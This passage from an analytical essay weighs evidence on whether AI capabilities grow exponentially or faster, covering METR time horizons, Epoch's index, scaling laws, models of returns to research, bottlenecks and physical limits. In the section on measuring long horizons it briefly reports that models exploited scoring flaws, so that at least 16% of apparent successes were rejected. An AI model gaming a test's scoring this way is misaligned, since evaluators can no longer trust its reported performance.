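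It is less clear whether the doubling time is still shortening, as it would if growth were hyperbolic. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That rate, a doubling about every 110 days or a tenfold increase every year, is much faster than the original trend but no faster than METR's January estimate of 89 days. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but so far the record looks more like a switch from one exponential to a steeper one than like continuous acceleration.

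### How much can we trust the growth rate?

Long time horizons are hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks, so few were left to show where its limit was. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR used estimates for the others. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours because the models had exploited flaws in the scoring.

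Growth rates are more robust than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time doesn't change if every horizon is too long by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, even though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

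An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to its most skilled professionals, those tasks would have taken less time than they would take typical professionals. METR would then have underestimated the length of the longest tasks, and therefore recent growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Ramez Naam, the software engineer whose example of Intel's chips Vinding borrowed, thinks METR's trend is a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps that large matter for judging what AI can do today, but if they stayed constant, they would not change the growth rate.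 But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, horizons would take longer to double in real work than on METR's tasks, though four months of data from one company are too little to establish this.

### Is a task that takes twice as long twice as hard?

Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon has grown by 40%. It is harder to say what that growth means for ability. The newsletter Understanding AI compares GPT-2's horizon of two seconds with GPT-5's of roughly three hours and suggests that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". But we could equally say that GPT-5 was about 12 doublings ahead. The equation that Kwa and colleagues fitted uses the *logarithm* of task length, so the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from ten to twenty.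 On that scale, models gained a fixed amount of ability each year.

The logarithm of human time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. With a constant doubling time of 129 days, each jump would take about 14 months, so improvement would be slow at first and then faster even though the horizon grew steadily.

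METR's time horizon could become infinite while other abilities lag behind, as could the average time between mistakes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. By METR's definition, the horizon would be infinite if a system succeeded at least half the time on tasks of every length.

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so some analysts prefer to measure the task length at which an AI system stops doing better than people. That length can more easily become infinite. Suppose an AI system's odds of success on one-hour tasks are twice a person's, and each doubling of task length divides the person's odds by 1.5.

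- If each doubling divides the AI's odds by 2, people overtake it on tasks of about five hours.
- If each doubling divides the AI's odds by 1.6, people overtake it only at about 1,700 hours.
- If each doubling divides the AI's odds by 1.5, people never overtake it, and the horizon is infinite.

The last step improves reliability slightly, but it raises the measure from 1,700 hours to infinity. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought that as tasks got longer, Claude 4.5's success rate already fell about as slowly as people's did.

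Other abilities seem to be lagging. METR's original tasks all had answers that a program could check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful attempts, works best on such tasks. The November 2026 update also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential trend in checkable software tasks is therefore weak evidence about the growth of general intelligence, even if we ignore the problem of scale.

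### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI models, tend to become useless quickly. A new benchmark is often so hard that every model fails, and a year or two later it may be so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its basic equation is

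expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three from models' benchmark scores. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect them through shared benchmarks. For example, if model X beats model Y on an easy benchmark and model Z beats X on a harder one, Epoch can place all three on a single scale.

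Scores on a single benchmark can seem to explode and then stall even when capability rises steadily. Suppose each gain of 14 points on a capability scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer on some benchmark by ten. A model that starts at 9% will reach 50% after one such gain, 91% after the second and 99% after the third.

Like chess ratings, the index measures the logarithm of odds, and its zero is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5. Percentage gains on the index therefore depend on Epoch's choice of reference scores. A rise from 160 to 174 is a gain of 8.75%, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same rise would be from 60 to 74, or 23%. The index is an interval scale at best, since even the claim that two 14-point gains are equal depends on the logistic function being the right curve.

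In September 2026, Epoch AI reported in a data insight that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. That gain is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and the new score was above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a few days later.

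The straight line from 2024 to 2026 is compatible with exponential growth in intelligence but isn't evidence for it. The index is on a logarithmic scale, so it would rise in a straight line even if some more fundamental quantity were growing exponentially. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year while the index gains 14 points, each point corresponds to a horizon about 18% longer, and the straight line and the exponential curve describe the same models. But we don't know that intelligence is the exponential of the index rather than the index itself.

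Sudden changes of pace are more informative than the overall shape of the curve. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year up to some date and by 28 points a year afterwards. Any smooth rescaling stretches or compresses the scale by almost the same factor just before and just after that date, so progress will also suddenly double in speed on the new scale. A suitable rescaling can, however, straighten a gradual bend.

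Part of the dispute about recent scores is whether such a change occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. A jump would raise the line without making it steeper. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the view that progress there has been about twice as fast. The public record scores from November fit either interpretation.

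Models with similar scores on a single index can also perform differently in practice, so a deviation of a few points from a trend line shouldn't be given much weight. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost level on the index.

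### Training loss and perplexity

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability of q, the loss for that token is −ln q, and developers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same result as e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

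In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used for training, if developers divide that power sensibly between a larger model and more training data. Ten times the computing power therefore reduces loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

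The next table starts from a loss of 3. Its last column shows how far the loss is above 1.7, assuming that no model could get below that level because text is partly unpredictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated a minimum of about 1.7 for its own data.

| Computing power | Loss | Perplexity | Loss above a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20.1 | 1.30 |
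| 10 | 2.67 | 14.5 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 10.8 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| Reduction at each step | 11%, 11%, 11% | 28%, 25%, 23% | 25%, 30%, 38% |

With each tenfold increase in computing power, loss improves by a constant percentage, perplexity by a shrinking percentage, and the distance from the floor by a growing one. A real model couldn't follow the simple power law all the way down to the floor. If developers use ten times as much computing power every two years, loss falls by a constant percentage per year. The reciprocal of the loss then grows exponentially, rising by about 12% with each tenfold increase, but there is no good reason to call that reciprocal intelligence.

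Thorstad thinks these power laws are too weak to support the case for an explosion. Leading versions don't even provide the proportionality that Chalmers requires, and several inputs can become bottlenecks, since extra computing power helps much less without more data. The objection about proportionality, unlike the one about bottlenecks, depends on the scale used to measure ability, because it relies on treating a small percentage change in loss as a small change in ability. Models can acquire important new abilities while their loss falls by only a few per cent. Thorstad accepts that abilities sometimes emerge suddenly, but he rightly says that this alone doesn't show that a series of such jumps would lead to superintelligence.

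On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

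Such a limit requires only an ordinal scale, not an interval or ratio scale. A rule that no company may train a model with a perplexity below 5 on some agreed text would work as long as lower perplexity reliably meant a more capable model, even if nobody knew whether going from 6 to 5 was a larger gain in capability than going from 7 to 6.

Kaplan, who now works at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Developers typically use this method after a model has learned to predict text, and it can make the model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions.

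If Kaplan is right, perplexity doesn't even rank current models reliably, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do. This also limits what we can learn about growth from the scaling laws. They described the main way to make models more capable in 2020, but much of the recent progress has come from training they don't cover.

### Does exponential computing power buy only linear progress?

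Thorstad argues more generally that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He relies on a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computer capacities produces at best linear growth in intelligence. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would need inputs that grow faster still.

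Thorstad also argues from Moore's law. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in those 50 years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He says anyone who accepts it has to explain in what sense it is true and why that kind of intelligence would give machines extraordinary powers.

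The chess and Go results are weak evidence for Thorstad's conclusion, because both use Elo ratings, which rise linearly when the odds of winning grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are better evidence, since an error in degrees has a true zero and a practical meaning, but they can be rescaled too. If a tenfold increase in computing power reduces the average error from 3 degrees to 2, and another reduces it from 2 to 1, the error falls by one degree each time, but accuracy measured as 1 divided by the error rises by 50% and then by 100%. A farmer may care more about the degrees, but that doesn't make degrees the right unit for intelligence.

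Thorstad anticipates the complaint that these measures don't track intelligence well, and invites his opponents to supply others that show consistent exponential increases. He says that nobody has yet provided a plausible one. METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is now an obvious candidate. It has grown exponentially for more than six years, on tasks that matter economically and bear directly on AI research. Thorstad could reply that METR chose the scale on which progress looks exponential. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to the scales in his own examples, on which progress looks linear. We therefore can't determine how fast intelligence grows from either kind of trend.

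A narrower version of the argument doesn't depend on how we measure performance. Computing power has a true zero and clear units, and it had to grow exponentially to produce all these trends. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds 14 points to the ECI and makes time horizons ten times as long. (These are round numbers for illustration.) If computing power grows tenfold each year, the index rises in a straight line and the horizon grows exponentially. If it instead grows by nine units a year, from 1 to 10, 19 and 28, both trends slow down:

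| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | 900% | 90% | 47% |
| Gain in the ECI | 14 points | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Growth in the time horizon | 900% | 90% | 47% |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes AI capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", software improvements that get more out of the same hardware. Finding these improvements takes researchers and experiments. Before AI did much of the work, research labour grew at a roughly constant exponential rate as companies hired more people. Cotra says this growth, together with the growth in computing power, was enough to keep progress steady even though each new improvement was harder to find.

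Thorstad mentions the objection that performance rises slowly because successive improvements get harder, not because computing power has weak effects. He answers that this would only change the source of the problem. That seems right for the trends measured so far, since they required exponentially growing inputs in either case.

The yearly percentages in METR's data therefore can't substitute for the percentage gain per unit of research that most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on. In the illustration above, the horizon grows at a constant relative rate as long as computing power does, but each additional unit of computing power adds the same number of minutes, so the second unit doubles the horizon while the hundredth lengthens it by only about 1%.

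## Can proportional growth last if improvements get harder to find?

In most fields that economists have measured, improvements take more research than they used to. Growth can still continue at a steady percentage rate if research effort grows too, which is how Moore's law lasted for decades. If AI systems take over the research, their own improvement supplies the extra effort. Growth then speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty and slows down if effort grows more slowly. It stays exactly proportional only if the two happen to match or if an outside factor, such as an exponentially growing supply of chips, keeps it steady.

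### Roth's model

Aaron Roth's 2018 model of a self-improving AI has two equations:

dR/dt = I

I = f(R)

R is the total research done so far and I is the system's intelligence. In the first equation, research accumulates at a rate equal to intelligence, so a system that does research twice as fast counts as twice as intelligent. This partly answers Vanessa Kosoy's complaint that the model lacks a defined scale. The function f describes how much intelligence a given amount of research produces.

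If f(R) = R, every unit of research adds one unit of intelligence. The first equation becomes dR/dt = R, and both research and intelligence grow exponentially. If f(R) is the square root of R, the equation becomes dR/dt = √R. Starting from R = 1, its solution is R = (1 + t/2)², so intelligence is 1 + t/2 and grows linearly, because research speeds up just enough to offset the diminishing returns. If f(R) is the cube root of R, each additional unit of intelligence takes longer than the last.

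| Intelligence produced by research R | Intelligence at time t | At t = 10 | At t = 100 | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | e^t | 22,026 | about 10^43 | 1 |
| R^(2/3) | (1 + t/3)² | 18.8 | 1,179 | 1/2 |
| R^(1/2) | 1 + t/2 | 6 | 51 | 0 |
| R^(1/3) | (1 + 2t/3)^(1/2) | 2.8 | 8.2 | −1 |

In Roth's most pessimistic case, intelligence is the logarithm of research. Intelligence is still below 17 after a million units of time, and reaching 30 would take about 370 billion units.

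The last column of the table comes from a general rule. If I = R^a, then dI/dt = aR^(a−1) × dR/dt. Substituting dR/dt = R^a and R = I^(1/a) gives

dI/dt = a × I^(2 − 1/a)

So p = 2 − 1/a, which equals 1 only if a = 1. For any a above 1, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

The exponential case allows percentage gains to become much harder, though Roth described it as having no diminishing returns at all. When the AI is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, a further 1% gain takes a thousand times as much research as the first 1% did, but no more time, because the AI also does research a thousand times as fast. Rising difficulty therefore slows proportional growth only if it rises faster than the speed of research.

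### Jones's equation and the knife-edge

Economists have a more flexible version of the same idea. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces several recent models of recursive self-improvement back to an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets their productivity. The other two constants describe two different obstacles:

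- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers "stepping on toes" by duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many people working at once make progress only 1.68 times as fast.
- β describes "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives a relative growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

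With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth in technology gradually declines towards zero. If the number of researchers instead grows by a constant percentage each year, technology settles into exponential growth at λ/β times that rate, because the growth in L^λ exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ at 1 and β at 2, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year can sustain technological growth of about 2% a year. Growth returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology grew faster for a while, for example, ideas would get harder to find more quickly, and growth would slow again.

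The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Constant relative growth in the past therefore required only that people keep increasing research effort exponentially, whatever the value of r.

Now suppose AI does the research and A is the efficiency of its software. The amount of AI labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power available. Twice as much computing power, or software that needs half as much, allows twice as many AI researchers to work. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

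dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential only when λ exactly equals β, which makes both p and r equal to 1. They are otherwise different quantities, though Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent called p here. If λ is 1, p equals 2 − 1/r, as in Roth's model, so it never exceeds 2 however large r is.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1, computing power is fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

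| β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 2 | half as long | 2.0 years |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 43% shorter | 2.3 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 13.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 3.4 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 5.3 times as long | 3.9 million years |

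Over ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain), it matters little whether r is slightly above or below the knife-edge value, but the difference between an r of 5 and an r of 0.5 is enormous.

The knife-edge also depends on holding computing power fixed. If computing power instead grows at a constant percentage rate as people add chips, and r is below 1, growth again settles at a constant rate. AI labour is proportional to computing power times software efficiency, and software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of labour. Software efficiency therefore doubles r/(1 − r) times for each doubling of computing power, which is once if r is 0.5 and four times if r is 0.8. Proportional growth could continue after AI researchers arrive, even as ideas get harder to find, for as long as the supply of chips keeps growing exponentially. If r is 1 or more, growth accelerates instead.

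The knife-edge also comes partly from choosing a simple power of A. Ord thinks his alternative, A log A, could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

### The evidence from semiconductors

The usual evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the percentage growth in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Many models of economic growth assume that this ratio is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of university-educated men, which gives less weight to lower-paid and presumably less talented staff.

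"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the semiconductor research of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but the effective number of researchers rose eighteenfold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Research productivity across the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and it fell in more than 85% of the individual companies in the paper's sample.

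These results are strong evidence against the claim that a constant amount of research produces constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises technology by a given percentage, and they acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

The same figures look very different if we imagine chips doing the research. Research effort grew by about 7% a year while the number of transistors grew by 35% a year, so transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, which makes r only about 0.3.

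Research productivity has fallen faster in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole, even though diminishing returns are much weaker in semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to how quickly companies expanded their research. Better chips are useful almost everywhere, so it was worth paying for more and more researchers, who used up the easier ideas sooner.

An eighteenfold rise in difficulty over about 21 doublings means that each doubling made the next one only about 15% harder. Suppose researchers who run on these chips work twice as fast after each doubling, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Each doubling then takes 15% more work than the last but is done at twice the speed, so it takes 57% as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the whole infinite series takes about 4.7 years, compared with four in Yudkowsky's version, which ignored the growing difficulty. The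 eighteenfold fall in productivity therefore delays the hypothetical endpoint by only about eight months.

The estimate of r doesn't depend much on the details. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of deciding which research to include, and their main alternatives put the rise in effort between eightfold and twenty-sixfold, which gives an r of about 7 and a little under 5, respectively. Intel's own research grew 347-fold, but even if we attributed all the progress to Intel, r would be about 2.6. Allowing for duplicated work doesn't lower r, because β falls along with λ. If λ is 0.75, β is about 0.15 and r is still 5. For r to be below 1, research effort would have had to grow more than three-million-fold, faster than the number of transistors.

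This figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI researchers, because chip companies also spend money on laboratories, equipment and materials, which more thinking by AI systems would not supply. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that r for computing power per dollar has recently been about 5 counting all inputs, but about 3 if human thinking accounts for 60% of them. They then raise the estimate because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, and lower it because the easiest improvements have been made and chips are approaching physical limits. They still think r is comfortably above 1, and give a 65% probability that automating chip research would by itself lead to accelerating progress if regulation and other human obstacles didn't prevent it. The adjustments are rough guesses, but an estimate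 of 3 leaves a lot of room for error before r falls to 1. The case for AI software is less clear, with estimates of r both above and below 1.

### Thorstad's case from harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish caught live near the surface and bite easily, while those that remain are deeper and more cautious. His examples include drug development, where the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

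Human research gets harder partly because the body of knowledge keeps growing, and Thorstad grants that AI researchers would cope with this better. But he thinks the main difficulty lies in the problems themselves, since any researcher who searches sensibly will find most of the easy improvements first. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

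Improvements do get harder to find, but the researchers' ability compounds as well. With the β of 0.2 from semiconductors, a thousandfold improvement makes each further percentage gain four times as hard, and a millionfold improvement makes it sixteen times as hard. If research speed rises in proportion to capability, the researchers are by then a thousand or a million times as fast. Harder ideas slow growth only if difficulty rises faster than research output, which requires β to exceed λ.

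Drug development is a better example for Thorstad than Moore's law. Each dollar of drug research bought fewer new drugs in absolute terms, whereas each unit of chip research added far more transistors than before. Crop yields also fit his case, since Bloom and colleagues estimate β at between 3.7 and 6.8 for wheat and soybeans, which puts r well below 1. Self-improvement will soon slow down if AI research resembles plant breeding, but not if it resembles chip-making. Neither case includes the feedback of an improved product doing further research, so researchers have to measure the returns in AI research directly.

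Thorstad treats the growing difficulty of finding ideas as one of several reasons to put the burden of proof on people who expect rapid growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. He doesn't claim it proves that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Putting the burden of proof there seems fair. Diminishing returns in semiconductors stayed weak through a three-million-fold improvement, but this doesn't show that they would stay weak in a different technology.

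### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's second objection is that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, as when engineers can speed up only nine tenths of it and gain at most a factor of ten. The general formula, known to computer scientists as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

Here q is the share of the original time taken by steps that nobody can speed up, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose AI does its part of the research 100 times as fast as people did. If people still have to do half the work themselves, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If they have to do a tenth, it goes nine times as fast. If they have to do a hundredth, it goes 50 times as fast, and it reaches 100 times only if AI does all the work.

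This makes the last few tasks very important. A sceptic can reasonably say that they are likely to be the hardest to automate, and may take as long as all the others combined. But if AI learns to do them over a short period, research will speed up sharply in that period. This speed-up doesn't depend on r, because it comes from removing the slow human steps rather than from making each improvement easier to find. Afterwards, r determines whether progress continues to accelerate or gradually slows.

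Some bottlenecks would remain even if AI did all the thinking. Thorstad mentions mining materials, building factories and generating enough electricity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that training a leading AI model takes about three months, producing a large stock of newly designed chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. They think a takeoff in minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom called fast, is very unlikely because of these delays and because computing power is limited. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both training time and the need for computing power to run experiments. For example, AI systems might make each round of training faster than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts this but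 expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

A bottleneck doesn't necessarily prevent a fast takeoff. Suppose research can never go more than ten times as fast as it did with human researchers. Once it reaches that speed, further gains in capability no longer speed it up, so hyperbolic growth ends. If each unit of research still brought the same percentage gain, the bottleneck would then produce constant relative growth, which is exponential, at ten times the old rate.

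Growth would be slower than exponential if ideas also get harder to find. With β at 0.2, a doubling that used to take two years would at first take 2.4 months, and each one after that would take about 15% longer than the last. Ten doublings would still take only about four years, compared with about 40 years for the original human workforce if it never grew.

The tenfold limit also assumes that the process stays the same. Faster researchers might redesign it, perhaps by replacing some slow experiments with simulations or by planning better so that they need fewer experiments. Thorstad is right that advocates who expect growth to keep accelerating need to explain how AI would get past every major bottleneck, but those who expect only a large, temporary increase in speed need to explain much less.

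### Physical limits

Thorstad again uses computer chips as his main example. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy passing through it, and too much energy overheats the chip. New factories cost billions of dollars. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects start to interfere with them. Many of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end within the decade, and most of the others thought it had already ended.

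Davidson and colleagues agree that such limits exist. They expect r to fall below 1 as a technology approaches its limit, so that any period of accelerating growth is part of an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. They and Thorstad disagree mainly about how far away the limits are. Davidson and colleagues express the remaining room as a possible increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it:

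| Source of improvement | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | a trillionfold (10^12) |
| Better chips | a millionfold (10^6) |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | a hundred-thousandfold (10^5) |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | a further billionfold (10^9) |

The estimate for chips is compatible with much of what Thorstad says. Davidson and colleagues think the current type of chip could improve only about a hundredfold. The rest of the millionfold gain would require new technology that gets close to Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy used by ordinary computation.

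The estimate for software is much less secure. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 calculations to train. They estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 while a person learns, so AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain. They add a further ten-millionfold gain for software better than the brain, but are very uncertain about its size. The human brain is good evidence that the first gain is possible, but there is no comparable example for the second.

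Even a trillionfold increase in effective computing power might not produce an enormous increase in ability. By one estimate, AI has recently needed about a thousand times as much effective computing power for each advance as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, a trillionfold increase would be enough for four more such advances. Those might take AI from human level to far beyond it, but the size of the increase in computing power doesn't establish this on its own.

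Physical limits rule out proportional growth that lasts forever, but hardly anyone predicts that. They would rule out a fast takeoff only if they took effect soon after AI reached human level. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) similarly found that, in the wider debate on AI and economic growth, people who appeal to physical limits or scarce resources often don't calculate how much growth those limits would still allow.

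### The hard intelligence hypothesis

According to the hard intelligence hypothesis, each gain in intelligence makes the next one so much harder that more intelligent designers can't keep up. Robin Hanson raised this possibility in his 1996 exchange with Yudkowsky. The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that ideas get harder to find, which is also true of semiconductors. In Roth's model, it means that intelligence rises less than proportionally with accumulated research, and in Jones's equation, that β is greater than λ. In both cases, r is below 1. Roth's logarithmic case is an extreme version, in which each additional unit of intelligence takes almost three times as much accumulated research as the last.

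If the hypothesis is true, self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips will slow down, and each step in Chalmers's chain of equal percentage gains will take longer than the last. The estimates of r for the whole economy and for crops make the hypothesis plausible. The semiconductor estimate is evidence against treating it as a general law of technology, though designing a better mind may be harder than fitting more transistors on a chip.

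The slowdown may also come too late to matter. Suppose r is 0.5, so that each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the first takes a week because AI systems already do research very quickly. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take 31 weeks. The next five take 19 years. Growth in this example is linear from the start, as in Roth's square-root case, but the first seven months might still alarm the people living through them. How quickly AI is improving when it takes over the research can matter as much as whether improvement later slows down.

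*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, allows for this kind of outcome by separating weak and strong versions of the hypothesis that AI research by AI will bring rapid progress. It defends both, but argues that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

Intelligent labour could also become cheap even if intelligence is hard to improve, as in Ord's labour explosion. The hard intelligence hypothesis would prevent such an explosion only if efficiency were equally hard to improve, or if extra researchers of the same ability were of little use. The second condition could well hold for some problems. For example, a million average mathematicians might not find a proof that needs one exceptional insight, however long they worked.

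Cheap labour also weakens the hypothesis in another way, because a growing economy can build more machines for AI workers to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an r of about 0.32 for US productivity, so strong diminishing returns are already part of their calculation. In their model, output is

Y = A K^b

A is productivity, and K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. b is how strongly output responds to more machines. The economy reinvests part of its output in machines and part in research. If machines and research both double, productivity doubles r times and the extra machines double output another b times, so output doubles r + b times. Growth accelerates if r + b is greater than 1.

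Today human labour is essential and its supply grows slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu take machines and other capital to account for about 0.3 of production, so b is about 0.3, the total is about 0.6, and reinvestment alone can't cause an explosion. If AI could do all human work, duplicating every factory and the AI that runs it should roughly double output. That would make b about 1 and the total 1.32, which leads to hyperbolic growth even though r is far below 1. Growth would still accelerate with b as low as 0.7.

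Christiano had made the same general point in reply to Roth, whose model doesn't allow for building more computers. He thought an explosion might take years rather than weeks if more computers had to be built. Land and some natural resources can't be copied, and a shortage of them would lower b. Erdil and Besiroglu count such shortages and regulation among the main reasons for doubt. They give roughly even odds that widespread automation will bring growth of at least 30% a year by the end of the century.

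## What does AI research itself show about the returns?

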